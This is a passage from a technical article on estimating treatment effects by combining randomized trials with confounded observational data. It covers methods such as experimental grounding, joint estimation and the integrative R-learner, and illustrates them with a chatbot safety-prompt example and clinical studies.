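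Mao and colleagues' function is the average outcome of everyone in the logs, treated or not, minus the trial's effect, so it is not a corrected contrast. For heavy users, the average is 8.0% and the trial's effect is −2.0 points, so the function equals 10.0 points. It would be 10.2 points if a coin toss had assigned the prompt in the logs, so its size doesn't show how severe the confounding is.

Mao and colleagues apply their method to surgery for early lung cancer. A trial with 697 patients found that removing part of a lobe was not inferior to removing the whole lobe, with a hazard ratio for overall survival of 0.95 (90% interval 0.72 to 1.26). In 15,000 records from a national cancer database, chosen to meet the trial's entry criteria, removing the whole lobe looked significantly better. The researchers suggest that surgeons chose the smaller operation for patients in poor health, which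 the database did not record. This is plausible, but the omnibus function would look the same if the smaller operation worked less well outside the trial's hospitals.

This ambiguity could change whether a company should keep a safety measure. Suppose the trial finds −2.0 for heavy users and the logs give +4.17. If transport holds, confounding explains the whole gap and the company should keep the prompt. But the same two numbers would appear if the logs had no confounding and the prompt really did harm people in ordinary use, perhaps because it interrupts conversations that trial participants were willing to resume. In that case, the company should withdraw it. Dimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate the two explanations. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) treats them as distinct problems that can occur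 together, which requires further assumptions about the size of each.

### Why an unrestricted bias function adds nothing

Even when transport holds, b is useful only if the analyst is willing to assume something about its shape. Suppose it could take any value in any group. Write τ̂(x) for the trial's estimate of the effect and ω̂(x) for the estimated log contrast. The estimated bias is ω̂(x) − τ̂(x), and subtracting it from the log contrast gives

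ω̂(x) − [ω̂(x) − τ̂(x)] = τ̂(x)

The corrected effect is the trial's estimate, with the trial's standard error. If the trial's estimate for heavy users were −1.0 by chance, the estimated bias would be 5.17 and the corrected effect would be −1.0, no matter how many users the log covered.

A more sophisticated method cannot avoid this, because the log contrast ω(x) is the sum of the effect and the bias, τ(x) + b(x). For any possible effect t, a bias of ω(x) − t would produce the same contrast, so only the trial can distinguish between possible effects. A harm rate must lie between 0% and 100%, which does limit b a little. For heavy users, this alone places the effect between −36 and +64 points, which adds nothing to the trial's interval of −3.7 to −0.3.

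The log contrast is therefore informative only if we restrict the bias function b. *Efficient estimation and data fusion under general semiparametric restrictions* (Li, 2024) shows that many published methods do this by restricting how average outcomes can vary across the combined data. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) also notes that such methods need some structure linking the two sources.

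The simplest restriction is that b is the same for everybody. The company could then estimate it from all 8,000 trial participants, and the standard error for heavy users would fall from 0.87 to 0.52 points. But this restriction is false in the example. The estimated bias would be about 4.48, the average of 6.17 and 2.80, and the corrected effects would be −0.3 for heavy users and −2.2 for light users. The analysis would rank the groups in the wrong order, and a typical 95% interval for heavy users, from −1.3 to +0.7, would exclude the true effect.

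A looser restriction may not help. With only two groups, a straight line can pass through any two values of b, so assuming that b is linear doesn't restrict it. With more groups, the bias still has to be simpler than the effect in some way, because if the analyst models both as linear functions of the same traits, the contrast in the logs identifies only the sum of each pair of coefficients. Yang and colleagues prove that the logs make the estimate more precise when the terms in the two models are linearly independent.

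Analysts can also restrict b with a probability distribution over its plausible values. Asiaee and Pal prove that the width of this distribution limits how much the log contrast can contribute, however large the log. Suppose the company believes that b for heavy users is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even an infinite log would then add only as much precision as about 750 extra heavy users in the trial, lowering the standard error from 0.87 to 0.80. Because b is actually 6.17, the log would also shift the average estimate from −2.0 to −1.0. A wider distribution would reduce this bias, but the log would also add less precision, and as the width grows without limit, the estimate approaches the one from the trial alone.

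The logs can still help by predicting outcomes. Suppose a model trained on logs uses age and hours of use to predict each trial participant's risk. The analyst can subtract the predictions from the outcomes before comparing the two arms, which removes some of the noise. Random assignment makes any prediction errors equal in both arms on average, so they introduce no bias. *Precise Unbiased Estimation in Randomized Experiments using Auxiliary Observational Data* (2021) develops a method of this kind that needs no statistical assumptions beyond the usual ones for a trial. In simulations by Jung and Yang, whose method also uses predictions, the gain in precision for the average effect stayed the same as they increased the bias in the logs.

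If b is unrestricted, the effect cannot be determined where the trial has no data. This includes gaps within the range the trial covers, because hours of use can take any value and the trial samples only some of them. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that a trial can detect bias in the logs, but that removing the bias requires an assumption about how smoothly it varies.

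### How live AI products strain the transport assumption

Yang and colleagues require the treatment and comparison conditions to be the same in both data sources. A drug stays the same between a trial and ordinary use, but a chatbot may change. The comparison condition for the prompt is the chatbot without it, and that chatbot changes whenever the company updates the model. Mao and colleagues call such differences in timing "lack of concurrency" and list them among the biases of real-world data.

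Suppose an update after the trial makes the chatbot better at supporting distressed users. Their risk falls from 20% to 16% without the prompt and from 15% to 14% with it, so the prompt's effect on heavy users shrinks from −2.0 to −0.8 points. In logs from after the update, the contrast is +4.5 points. A company that compared these logs with the old trial would estimate a bias of 6.5 points, subtract it, and get −2.0, which is two and a half times the prompt's current benefit. Using only logs from the same dates and model version as the trial would avoid this error. This would shrink the log, but even with 50,000 heavy users instead of a million, the standard error of the log contrast would be 0.27 points, less than a third of the trial's.

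Taking part in a study can also change how people behave. Kallus and colleagues warn that transport fails if people react differently to a treatment because they know they are in a study. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) calls such influences trial engagement effects, which include extra care and regular contact with researchers. An ordinary A/B test that users don't notice would largely avoid these effects. But a chatbot's logs seldom record whether someone came to harm, so a trial of the prompt might need consent forms and regular questionnaires about mood.

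If the questionnaires lowered everyone's risk by the same number of points, the difference between the arms would still be correct. If they already led distressed people to seek help, as the prompt is meant to do, the trial would understate the prompt's effect on people who receive no questionnaires. Recording more traits would not solve this, because the same person would respond differently inside and outside the study. *Comparing randomized trials* (2026) therefore defines potential outcomes by both the assigned treatment and the conditions of the trial. Comparing effects between trials then requires assuming that people with the same recorded traits would respond alike under the same trial conditions, whichever trial they had joined.

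A partial rollout creates another difference when the product learns from its users. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the problem at the gaming platform Roblox. When a small share of users gets a new recommender, the old one still shapes most of the training data, which games become popular, and what creators choose to make. The new version may therefore do worse in the test than it would if everyone had it. Zheng and Zhao define algorithm adaptation bias as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of a full launch. It has two parts:

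[new version in the test − new version at full launch] − [old version in the test − old version with no test]

If only 5% of users get the new version, the old version runs in nearly its normal environment, so the second bracket is close to zero. Most of the bias then comes from testing the new version in an environment that the old one shaped.

Roblox launched a new thumbnail format in two phases. Both times, A/B tests before launch showed no significant effect on key metrics, but analyses after launch found an improvement. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in testing. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators adapted their thumbnails and that the recommender amplified the content the new format favored. They give no effect sizes and do not explain how they separated these gains from the effects of other changes after launch, so the cases illustrate the problem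 but do not show how large it is.

For a safety measure, the bias could go in either direction. A model retrained mostly on conversations without the prompt might respond badly after the prompt appears, so the trial would understate the benefit of a full launch. If users learned to evade a measure once everyone had it, the trial would overstate the benefit. Logs from the same period cannot correct for this, because they come from the same mixture of versions. Subtracting b from an estimate based on those logs gives, at best, the effect under a partial rollout.

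One remedy is again to train each version on its own log, though Zheng and Zhao warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to roll out the prompt in stages, including one at 50% of users, and check whether the estimated effect changes. If the prompt's effect on heavy users were −2.0 points when 5% of users had it and −1.2 when half did, and the difference was larger than chance could explain, the company would have reason to expect an even smaller benefit from a full launch.

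## Experimental grounding: correcting a log model with trial data

If an analyst has to restrict the bias function, a linear form is a natural first choice. Kallus and colleagues assume b(x) is a weighted sum of the recorded traits but let the effect take any shape. Their method, experimental grounding, fits a flexible model to the logs and uses the trial only to learn a simple correction to that model.

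### Fitting the correction

The method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the log contrast, ω̂(x), to the logs. One way is to predict outcomes separately for treated and untreated users and subtract one prediction from the other.
2. Turn each trial participant's outcome Y into a signal of the effect. If e(x) is the probability that a participant with traits x received the measure, the signal is s = Y / e(x) for treated participants and s = −Y / (1 − e(x)) for untreated ones.
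3. Subtract the log model's prediction from each signal, and regress the difference on the participants' traits. The coefficients θ̂ are the values of θ that minimize Σ [sᵢ − ω̂(Xᵢ) − θ·Xᵢ]².
4. Add the correction to the log model: τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + θ̂·x.

Here θ·x is the weighted sum of the traits. The fitted correction estimates −b(x). If the traits include a constant, the correction can also remove a bias that is the same for everyone.

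A single signal is a very poor guess at anyone's effect, but the average of many is correct. For participants with traits x,

E[s | X = x] = e(x) × E[Y | T = 1, X = x] / e(x) − (1 − e(x)) × E[Y | T = 0, X = x] / (1 − e(x))

= E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x] = τ(x)

The first line splits participants by treatment, and the probabilities cancel. The second line follows from random assignment. In the running example, a coin toss decides who gets the prompt, so the signal is +200 percentage points for a treated participant who comes to harm, −200 for an untreated participant who comes to harm, and 0 for everyone else. Among heavy users, 7.2% of the treated half and 9.2% of the untreated half come to harm, so the average signal is 7.2 − 9.2 = −2.0 points, which is the true effect.

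The weighting can add a lot of noise. With exactly 2,000 heavy users in each arm, the average signal is the difference between the two harm rates. If the company instead tossed a coin for each person, one arm would typically end up about 60 people larger than the other, and the average signal would not be adjusted for that. The standard error would rise only from 0.87 to 0.91 points, because most people have an outcome of 0. But if the company recorded a 1 for each person who avoided harm, instead of for each person who suffered it, the same trial would have a standard error of 3.0 points. The company can reduce this noise by again subtracting a prediction from each participant's outcome, this time before weighting.

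### Conditions for a correct answer

Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected effects approach the true ones as both data sets grow. Besides a valid trial and the transport assumption, the theorem has six conditions:

1. The log model approaches the true log contrast as the logs grow.
2. The logs cover everyone in the trial, so no kind of person is common in the trial but vanishingly rare in the logs.
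3. The bias is linear in the traits.
4. The traits vary enough within the trial to determine every coefficient.
5. Outcomes, traits and predictions have finite fourth moments, which rules out too many extreme values. This holds automatically if they are all bounded.
6. Every trial participant had a real chance of each treatment, which a coin toss guarantees.

Let r(n) be the log model's mean squared error with n logged users, and let m be the number of trial participants. The squared error of the corrected effects shrinks at least as fast as r(n) + 1/m. With millions of logged users, r(n) may be negligible. Quadrupling the number of trial participants then halves the typical error, as it would for a simple average, even if the effect varies with the traits in a complicated way. A flexible model of the effect fitted to the trial alone would generally improve more slowly.

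The third condition is strictly weaker than the usual assumption that the logs have no hidden confounders, because zero bias is a linear function whose coefficients are all zero. If the logs are unconfounded, the fitted correction will be close to zero in a large trial. The condition can still be false, because there is no particular reason to expect hidden confounding to produce a linear bias.

### Estimates for people outside the trial

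The second condition requires the logs to cover the people in the trial, but the trial does not have to cover everyone in the logs. An analyst can therefore fit the correction on trial participants and apply it to users unlike any of them. The analyst could also extrapolate from the trial alone, but only by assuming a formula for the effect. With grounding, the analyst takes the shape of the effect from the logs and extrapolates only the correction.

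Kallus and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that has one recorded trait, x, which lies between −1 and 1 in the trial and mostly between −3 and 3 in the logs. The true effect is 1 + 2x + 0.75x², and the bias is b(x) = x, so the log contrast is 1 + 3x + 0.75x². At x = 3, the effect is 13.75 and the log contrast is 16.75. The effect curves only slightly between −1 and 1, and the best straight line through that range predicts an effect of only 7.25 at x = 3. The curve is clear in the logs, and subtracting the bias of 3 from the log contrast gives the correct effect of 13.75. The fitted model came reasonably close to the true effect across the whole range. Since the simulated bias is exactly linear, this result shows how the method performs when its main assumption holds.

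Whether an analyst can extrapolate depends on how the data describe people. If the trial enrolled only adults and the correction includes a yes-or-no variable for being a teenager, that variable is "no" for every participant, so the trial data cannot determine its coefficient and the fourth condition fails. If the correction uses age in years instead, the trial data determine the coefficient, and the method produces an estimate for 15-year-olds. That estimate depends on the bias changing with age at the same rate between 15 and 18 as it does among adults.

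### The Tennessee class-size test

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on real data from Tennessee's STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. They had first-grade test scores for 4,218 pupils, 1,805 of them in small classes. For the trial, they drew between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 pupils at rural or inner-city schools. To stand in for confounded logs, they took the remaining pupils from those schools and all 1,407 from urban or suburban ones, then dropped every small-class pupil whose score was in the top half for that type of area. This made small classes look less effective than they were. They also hid the type of area from every method, but kept traits such as gender, race, date of birth, free school lunches and the pupil's teacher.

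They compared grounding with three simpler approaches: a model of the signals in the trial, the difference between separate models of treated and untreated pupils in the trial, and the same difference in the logs. Each approach used either ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE) between predicted effects and the signals of held-out pupils from outside the trial sample, including the high scorers missing from the logs. Grounding was consistently more accurate than the alternatives and improved as the trial grew.

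Each signal is roughly plus or minus twice a pupil's score, so much of the RMSE is unpredictable noise. This noise affects all the methods equally, which makes the ranking fair but obscures how much better grounding was. The artificial confounding also probably suited a linear correction, because a single cutoff applied to all small-class pupils in each type of area, so the bias would change smoothly with a pupil's expected score. Confounding in real logs may be less regular.

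### When the correction is too simple

In the running example, assuming the same bias for both groups ranks them in the wrong order, with corrected effects of −0.3 for heavy users and −2.2 for light users. Subtracting the same number from both contrasts leaves the difference between them at 1.86 points, as it was in the logs, so heavy users still appear to do worse. The average of the two corrected effects, −1.25, is exactly right, so a company that checked only the average would not find the error.

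With longer formulas too, least squares makes the corrected model agree with the trial on each term in the correction, and everything else comes from the logs. If the correction is only a constant, the trial determines the average effect and the logs determine how the groups differ, which is what the company wanted to learn from the trial.

The trial can detect this mistake. The two biases differ by 3.36 points, and the trial's estimate of that difference has a standard error of 1.05, so a test would reject equal biases about 89% of the time. But with only two groups, the company's only alternative is to estimate a separate bias for each, which returns the trial's estimates. The company would need a third group to fit a line to the biases and check the fit.

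Suppose light users spend one hour a day with the chatbot, heavy users spend four, and 10% of users are in distress for each daily hour of use. The company adds 4,000 medium users, who spend two and a half hours, to the trial and fits a straight line to the three biases. It also applies the line to people who spend eight hours a day, none of whom were in the trial. If the trial's estimates equaled the true effects, the results would be as follows, in percentage points:

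| Hours a day | 1 (light) | 2.5 (medium) | 4 (heavy) | 8 (not in trial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 10% | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Log contrast | +2.30 | +3.93 | +4.17 | 0.00 |
| True bias | +2.80 | +5.18 | +6.17 | +4.00 |
| Bias on the fitted line | +3.03 | +4.72 | +6.40 | +10.88 |
| **Corrected effect** | **−0.73** | **−0.79** | **−2.23** | **−10.88** |
| **True effect** | **−0.50** | **−1.25** | **−2.00** | **−4.00** |

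Within the trial's range, the line ranks the three groups correctly, though narrowly, and reduces noise by pooling information across them. For medium users, the typical error from noise and misfit combined falls from 0.74 points with the trial alone to 0.63 with the line. For heavy users it falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and for light users it rises slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61. The gains are small however large the log is, because fitting a line to three groups barely restricts the estimates.

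At eight hours, the line would lead the company to estimate almost three times the prompt's real benefit. The line keeps rising, but the true bias begins to fall, because the people with and without the prompt become alike again as a group approaches 100% in distress. The 95% interval, from −15.0 to −6.8, would exclude the true effect.

The trial would probably miss the curve in the bias. Among medium users, the true bias is only 0.7 points above the midpoint of the other two groups' biases, and a test for curvature would detect that difference about 12% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take around 160,000 participants instead of 12,000. Adding more groups between one and four hours would help show the shape of the bias in that range, but each group would need enough people to measure its bias. However many groups it adds there, the company would still have to enroll some people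 who use the product for eight hours to learn what happens at that level.

*Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) is more cautious about estimating effects for people outside a trial. It compares observational estimates with the trial's results where the two overlap, and looks for an estimate that is already right, though there may be none. It does not assume that the confounding can be corrected.

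### Learning the correction's ingredients from the logs

A straight line in hours of use was the wrong shape, but a line in some other quantity might have worked. Hatt, Berrevoets and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, use the logs to find such quantities. Their method, CorNet, trains a neural network on the logs to turn the recorded traits into a set of features, φ(x), that predict outcomes. It gives the features one set of weights, w₁, for treated users and another, w₀, for untreated users. It then keeps the features fixed and uses the trial to learn a change in each set of weights, δ₁ and δ₀. The estimated effect is

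τ̂(x) = φ(x)·[(w₁ + δ₁) − (w₀ + δ₀)]

The bias can therefore be a nonlinear function of the traits, as long as it is linear in the features. The crucial assumption is that features that predict outcomes well in the logs also describe the bias well. Because CorNet fits the outcomes in each trial arm directly, it does not need inverse-probability weights.

Hatt and colleagues also derive a bound on the mean squared error that holds for finite samples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

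(C_features + C_outcomes) / √n + D × C_bias / √m

where n and m are again the sizes of the logs and the trial. Each C measures the complexity of one part of the model, and D is the largest ratio between how common a kind of user is in the logs and in the trial. The corresponding bound for the trial alone divides the complexity of the features and the outcome models by √m, again multiplied by a factor like D. Combining the sources is therefore attractive when the logs are large and the bias is simpler than the outcomes. If the bias is very complex, Hatt and colleagues advise using only the trial. These are upper limits on the error, so a lower bound for one method does not prove that it is more accurate.

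The bound also does not support extrapolation, because D is infinite if a kind of user appears in the logs but never in the trial. In a simulation where the trial covered only part of the range of the logs, CorNet still did better than either source alone, but the simulation was built so that the bias was linear in the shared features.

With many features and few participants, even δ is hard to estimate. One version of CorNet therefore penalizes large changes in the weights, which tends to set most of the changes to zero. Hatt and colleagues argue that confounding often affects only some features, for example when hospitals record certain diagnoses differently. The penalty reduced the error in two of their three tests on real data, from 0.59 to 0.41 and from 0.42 to 0.25, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.23 in the third, perhaps because the bias there involved most of the features. A strong enough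 penalty removes the correction altogether and leaves the log contrast, which for heavy users in the running example would give an estimated harmful effect of +4.17 points.

### Logs without one treatment, and trials without full compliance

Experimental grounding starts by comparing treated and untreated users in the logs, so it needs both groups. A company may have only one, for example because it recorded outcomes only for people who turned the prompt on. *Combining Incomplete Observational and Randomized Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Yao and Cui, 2024) proposes a method for such data. The method compares the treated people in the logs with everyone in both arms of the trial and treats the difference as the bias. It then subtracts this bias from the logged outcomes and fits one model to all the treated people and another to all the untreated people, giving the logs and the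 trial equal weight.

Comparing treated logged users with the trial's treated arm alone would give the correct bias. The method compares them with both arms, which counts half the effect as bias. In the logs, heavy users with the prompt have a harm rate of 10.67%, and the two trial arms average 8.2%, so the method estimates a bias of 2.47 points instead of 3.47. Subtracting this from the logged rate gives 8.2% instead of 7.2%, and averaging that with the trial's treated arm gives 7.7%. The rate without the prompt is 9.2%, so the estimated effect is −1.5 points instead of −2, however large the trial. If the logs also include untreated users, the method adds their outcomes without any correction, and the estimate shrinks to −0.15 points.

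In Yao and Cui's experiments, the method still had a lower error than the trial alone in all nine tests with one treatment missing from the logs, though three were near ties. Some of the trials had as few as 20 participants. At that size, losing a quarter of the effect may matter less than reducing the noise, but this would not be true of a trial with thousands of participants.

Sometimes the company can randomize only an invitation to use the measure. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects by Combining Weak Instruments and Observational Data* (2024) extends the parametric correction to such experiments. It weights participants using estimates of how strongly the invitation changes uptake, and it calculates those weights with data from participants who were not used to fit the correction. The paper argues that the method can be worthwhile even if it leaves some bias, because the alternatives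 are confounded logs or the very noisy estimates produced when few people respond to an invitation.

### How grounding did in later comparisons

Later researchers often found grounding less accurate than using the trial alone. Hatt and colleagues tested it on the STAR data, an HIV drug trial and a job-training experiment, with trials of only 16 to 24 people. Its error was more than twice the trial-only error on STAR, about 1.4 times on the HIV data, and over five times on the job-training data. CorNet with the penalty had 25% to 40% of the trial-only error. Hatt and colleagues attribute grounding's poor results to its inverse-probability weighting. Their evidence is good, because grounding improved substantially when they avoided the weights by correcting the treated and untreated outcomes separately. The original version also improved with 64 to 96 participants, but it remained less accurate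 than the trial alone.

Yao and Cui found the same in five of six tests, which used trials of 40 people or about 280 pupils and simulated outcomes. CorNet also did worse than the trial alone in both tests that included it, so its earlier success may not carry over to other data. But the results varied widely from run to run, and in each paper the researchers' own method performed best.

In their simulations, Jung and Yang replaced the raw weighted outcomes with less noisy scores. Grounding then had between 0.90 and 1.30 times the mean squared error of the trial alone. It reduced the error by up to 10% in their synthetic data but mostly increased it on two standard benchmarks, whereas their own method, which does not model the bias, always reduced it. On one benchmark, grounding's error was 14% higher than the trial's with 300 participants and 30% higher with 3,000. Noise from the weighting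 would have shrunk as the trial grew, so the likely cause is that grounding fitted a straight-line correction to a curved bias. That error remains even as a larger trial makes the trial's own estimates more accurate.

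## Estimating the effect and the bias together

Experimental grounding corrects a log model after the analyst has fitted it. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the effect and the bias in one calculation. They write each as a formula with unknown coefficients, such as a constant plus a multiple of daily hours of use, and choose coefficients that fit both the trial and the logs.

### Taking the effect and the bias out of the outcome

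Let L be 1 for a user in the logs and 0 for a trial participant. Let e(x) be the share of users with traits x who have the measure, calculated separately for each data source. The adjusted outcome is

H = Y − T·τ(x) − L·[T − e(x)]·b(x)

Yang and colleagues write λ(x) where this formula has b(x), because the two are equal under their assumptions. If τ and b are correct, H has the same average among treated and untreated users with the same traits. In the trial, subtracting the effect from treated participants' outcomes leaves the average they would have had without the measure, which equals the untreated average because of random assignment. In the logs, treated users' average outcome exceeds untreated users' by ω(x) = τ(x) + b(x). The first subtraction removes τ(x) from this difference, and the second removes b(x) because T − e(x) is one higher for treated users.

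In the running example, 36% of the heavy users in the logs have the prompt. With an effect of −2.0 and a bias of 6.17, the adjusted harm rate is 10.67 + 2.0 − 0.64 × 6.17 = 8.72% for users with the prompt and 6.5 + 0.36 × 6.17 = 8.72% for users without it. An effect of −1.0 and a bias of 5.17 would also make the two rates equal, at 8.36%, because the logs determine only the sum of the effect and the bias. In the trial, only an effect of −2.0 makes the adjusted rates equal. An effect of −1.0 would leave them at 8.2% with the prompt and 9.2% without it.

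To turn this into equations, let τ(x) = α·f(x) and b(x) = β·g(x), where f and g are the lists of terms in each formula and α and β are their coefficients. Let μ be the predicted average of H for each user's traits and data source, and σ² its variance around that average. The coefficients solve

Σ f(Xᵢ)(Tᵢ − eᵢ)(Hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ² = 0, summed over everyone

Σ g(Xᵢ)(Tᵢ − eᵢ)(Hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ² = 0, summed over the logs

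Each coefficient has its own equation. This version applies when outcomes vary equally with and without the measure. Otherwise, a share weighted by the variances replaces eᵢ. Yang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no regular estimator that relies on the same assumptions has a smaller variance.

Before solving the equations, the analyst has to estimate e, μ and σ². Since μ depends on H, and H depends on the unknown coefficients, the analyst starts with rough estimates of those coefficients. The analyst fits the effect to the trial's differences between treated and untreated participants, then fits the bias to what remains of the log contrast after subtracting the fitted effect. These estimates give a first version of H, which the analyst uses to fit μ and σ². The analyst can then solve the equations. They may have more than one solution, so the search should start from the rough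 estimates.

### When the logs make the estimate more precise

Yang and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the joint estimate is at least as precise in large samples as the estimate from the trial alone. The two are equally precise when

f(x) = M·g(x)

for some fixed matrix M, which means that every term in the effect is a combination of terms in the bias. For linear formulas and complete follow-up, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Analysis of High-dimensional RCT and RWD Subject to Censoring*, prove that this is the only case without a gain. In every other case, the gain in precision (one divided by the variance) grows in proportion to the number of logged users.

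Suppose the company wants to know whether the prompt works better on phones than on desktops, and heavy users are split evenly between the two. With only the trial's 4,000 heavy users, the estimated difference between the two effects has a standard error of 1.73 points. Suppose the company then models the effect as a constant plus a phone term, and the bias as a constant. A constant bias cancels when the company compares devices, so adding a log of a million heavy users reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.12. The standard error of the effect on phone users falls only from 1.21 to 0.87, because the logs cannot separate the constant in the effect from the constant in the bias. If the company also adds a phone term to the bias, every standard error returns to its value from the trial alone, however large the log is.

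Leaving the phone term out of the bias is a strong assumption, because the bias can differ between phones and desktops even when the same kinds of users turn the prompt on. Suppose distress is equally common on both devices, and distressed users are equally likely to turn the prompt on. The prompt lowers a distressed user's risk from 20% to 14% on phones and to 16% on desktops. The true effects on heavy users are −2.4 points on phones and −1.6 on desktops, a difference of −0.8. The log contrasts are +3.50 and +4.83, a difference of −1.33. The logs exaggerate the difference because distressed users are overrepresented among logged users with the prompt. The joint estimate of the difference between devices would have an interval from about −1.57 to −1.10, which excludes the true value of −0.8, and the trial would detect the unequal biases only about 6% of the time.

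The comparison by hours of use has a different problem. The prompt's effect is exactly −0.5 points for each daily hour, while the bias rises and then falls. A bias formula that can follow that curve, with a constant, hours and hours squared, already contains both terms of the effect formula. A company that used this formula to allow for the true shapes would gain nothing from the logs.

Yang and colleagues ran simulations that met the condition for a gain. Each had 300 trial participants and 5,000 logged people, with a bias that was linear in the traits and an effect that also had squared terms. With hidden confounding, adding the logs reduced the variance of the estimated effect from 0.083 to 0.040 for a person with average traits, and from 3.25 to 0.71 for someone three standard deviations below average on one trait. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. For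 the average effect over everyone, the variance barely changed, from 0.038 to 0.036, because estimating the constant in the bias used up most of the information the logs could add about the overall level of the effect.

### Errors in the supporting models

Many causal estimators are doubly robust, which means that they approach the right answer if the analyst has a correct model of either treatment or outcomes. The joint estimate lacks this property because e(x) is part of H, so an analyst with the wrong e(x) removes the wrong amount of bias. It has a related property called rate-double robustness. Errors in the supporting models affect the estimate through

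(error in e)² + (error in e) × (error in μ)

and become negligible if this sum shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the total number of people. If both errors shrink in proportion to N^(−0.3), for example, the sum shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.6), which is fast enough. The analyst can therefore use machine learning models that improve slowly with more data and still get valid intervals. Very complex models may require sample splitting, in which the analyst fits them to one set of people and solves the equations with another. A poor model of σ² makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. None of this protects against a wrong formula for the effect or the bias.

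### Chemotherapy after lung-cancer surgery

Yang and colleagues applied the method to chemotherapy after surgery for early lung cancer. The trial randomly assigned 156 patients to chemotherapy and 163 to observation. The registry had 15,166 similar patients, of whom 4,263 received chemotherapy. The outcome was recurrence within three years. They modeled the effect as a function of tumor size and its square, and the bias as a linear function of tumor size, age, sex, income and several other traits. The results below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The pooled analysis combines the two sources and assumes no hidden confounding.

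| | Trial alone | Pooled | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at the average tumor size (4.8 cm) | −10.6 (−20.4 to −0.7) | −7.4 (−9.1 to −5.7) | −10.2 (−18.0 to −2.4) |
| Tumor-size term, per 1.7 cm | −1.9 (−11.5 to +7.8) | +9.8 (+7.5 to +12.1) | −1.7 (−5.5 to +2.2) |
| Squared term | +1.3 (−2.7 to +5.4) | −1.5 (−1.9 to −1.0) | +1.1 (−5.4 to +7.6) |
| Average effect | −9.2 (−14.9 to −3.6) | −8.8 (−10.0 to −7.7) | −9.1 (−12.9 to −5.3) |

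Adding the registry improved the precision of the average effect about as much as doubling the trial would have. The evidence that the effect differs between patients is much weaker. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of chemotherapy depends on tumor size and that it significantly helps patients whose tumors measure 2.8 to 7.0 cm. But the joint intervals for both size terms include zero, and the benefit may be significant only in the middle range because the intervals are wider at the extremes. The pooled analysis gives narrow intervals and a strong size pattern, but confounding could have produced that pattern.

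The squared term is the only part of the effect that the bias formula leaves out, so its estimate should have become more precise. Instead, its standard error rose from 2.1 to 3.3 points. The theorem rules out such a loss of precision in large samples, so either this trial is too small for the theorem to apply or the estimated standard errors are unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also checked their formulas with an over-identification test, which uses more equations than there are coefficients and checks whether the fitted coefficients nearly satisfy the extra ones. They designed the test to detect whether richer formulas were needed, including one with squared tumor size in the bias, and found no significant misfit (p = 0.55). The trial had only 319 patients, so this is weak support for the assumed formulas. The whole gain from adding the registry depends on them, and there would be no gain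 if squared tumor size did belong in the bias.

### One loss function for flexible models

The integrative R-learner of Wu and Yang (2022), in *Integrative R-learner of heterogeneous treatment effects combining experimental and observational studies*, allows more flexible models of both functions. The analyst first predicts each person's outcome from their traits and data source, without using their treatment. If m(x) is this prediction, then apart from noise

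Y − m(x) = [T − e(x)] × [τ(x) + L·b(x)]

Heavy users in the logs have an average harm rate of 8.0%, and the rate among those with the prompt is 2.67 points higher. Dividing this difference by T − e(x), which is 0.64 for them, gives 4.17, the sum of the effect and the bias. In the trial, the average is 8.2%, and the rate among participants with the prompt is 1.0 point lower. Dividing −1.0 by 0.5 gives the effect, −2.0.

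The learner then chooses both functions to minimize a single quantity:

Σ { Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) − [Tᵢ − e(Xᵢ)]·[τ(Xᵢ) + Lᵢ·b(Xᵢ)] }² + penalty on τ + penalty on b

Small errors in m and e again have little influence, a property called Neyman orthogonality. Wu and Yang use separate penalties so that the effect estimate can improve if the bias is smooth or involves few traits. They prove that the method's estimate approaches the true effect and is at least as efficient in large samples as using the trial alone. They report that the method outperformed alternatives in simulations and in data adapted from an educational experiment.

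The penalties matter most when the trial is small, because the fit to the logs depends only on the sum τ + b, and a small trial may not show whether a pattern comes from the effect or the bias. In that case, an analyst who penalizes curvature more heavily in the bias than in the effect will attribute a curve in the log contrast to the effect. That would be wrong in the running example, where the effect is linear in hours and the bias is curved.

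### Many traits and incomplete follow-up

Ye and colleagues extend the approach to data with many traits and censored outcomes, such as the time until a harmful episode when some users leave before having one. They shift all the weight of censored users to people observed for longer. For example, if five users start with equal weight, one has an episode and the next leaves without having one, the fifth belonging to the user who left is divided equally among the remaining three. This requires that, among people who would have an episode at the same time, leaving is unrelated to treatment, recorded traits or data source. The condition would fail if users without the prompt abandoned the chatbot sooner, or if the trial followed people for longer than the logs did.

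They also use penalties that can set coefficients to exactly zero, which helps them use the data to choose which traits belong in the effect and which in the bias. Their main simulations had 2,500 people, about a fifth of them in the trial. Eight traits changed the effect, each with a coefficient of 2 or −2, and four of these also changed the bias. The table shows the results with 20 recorded traits and hidden confounding. In the table, bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the truth.

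| Censored | Traits that change | Method | Bias | Standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Effect and bias | Trial alone | 0.08–0.10 | 0.19–0.20 | 93% |
| 20% | Effect and bias | Joint | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.18 | 95–96% |
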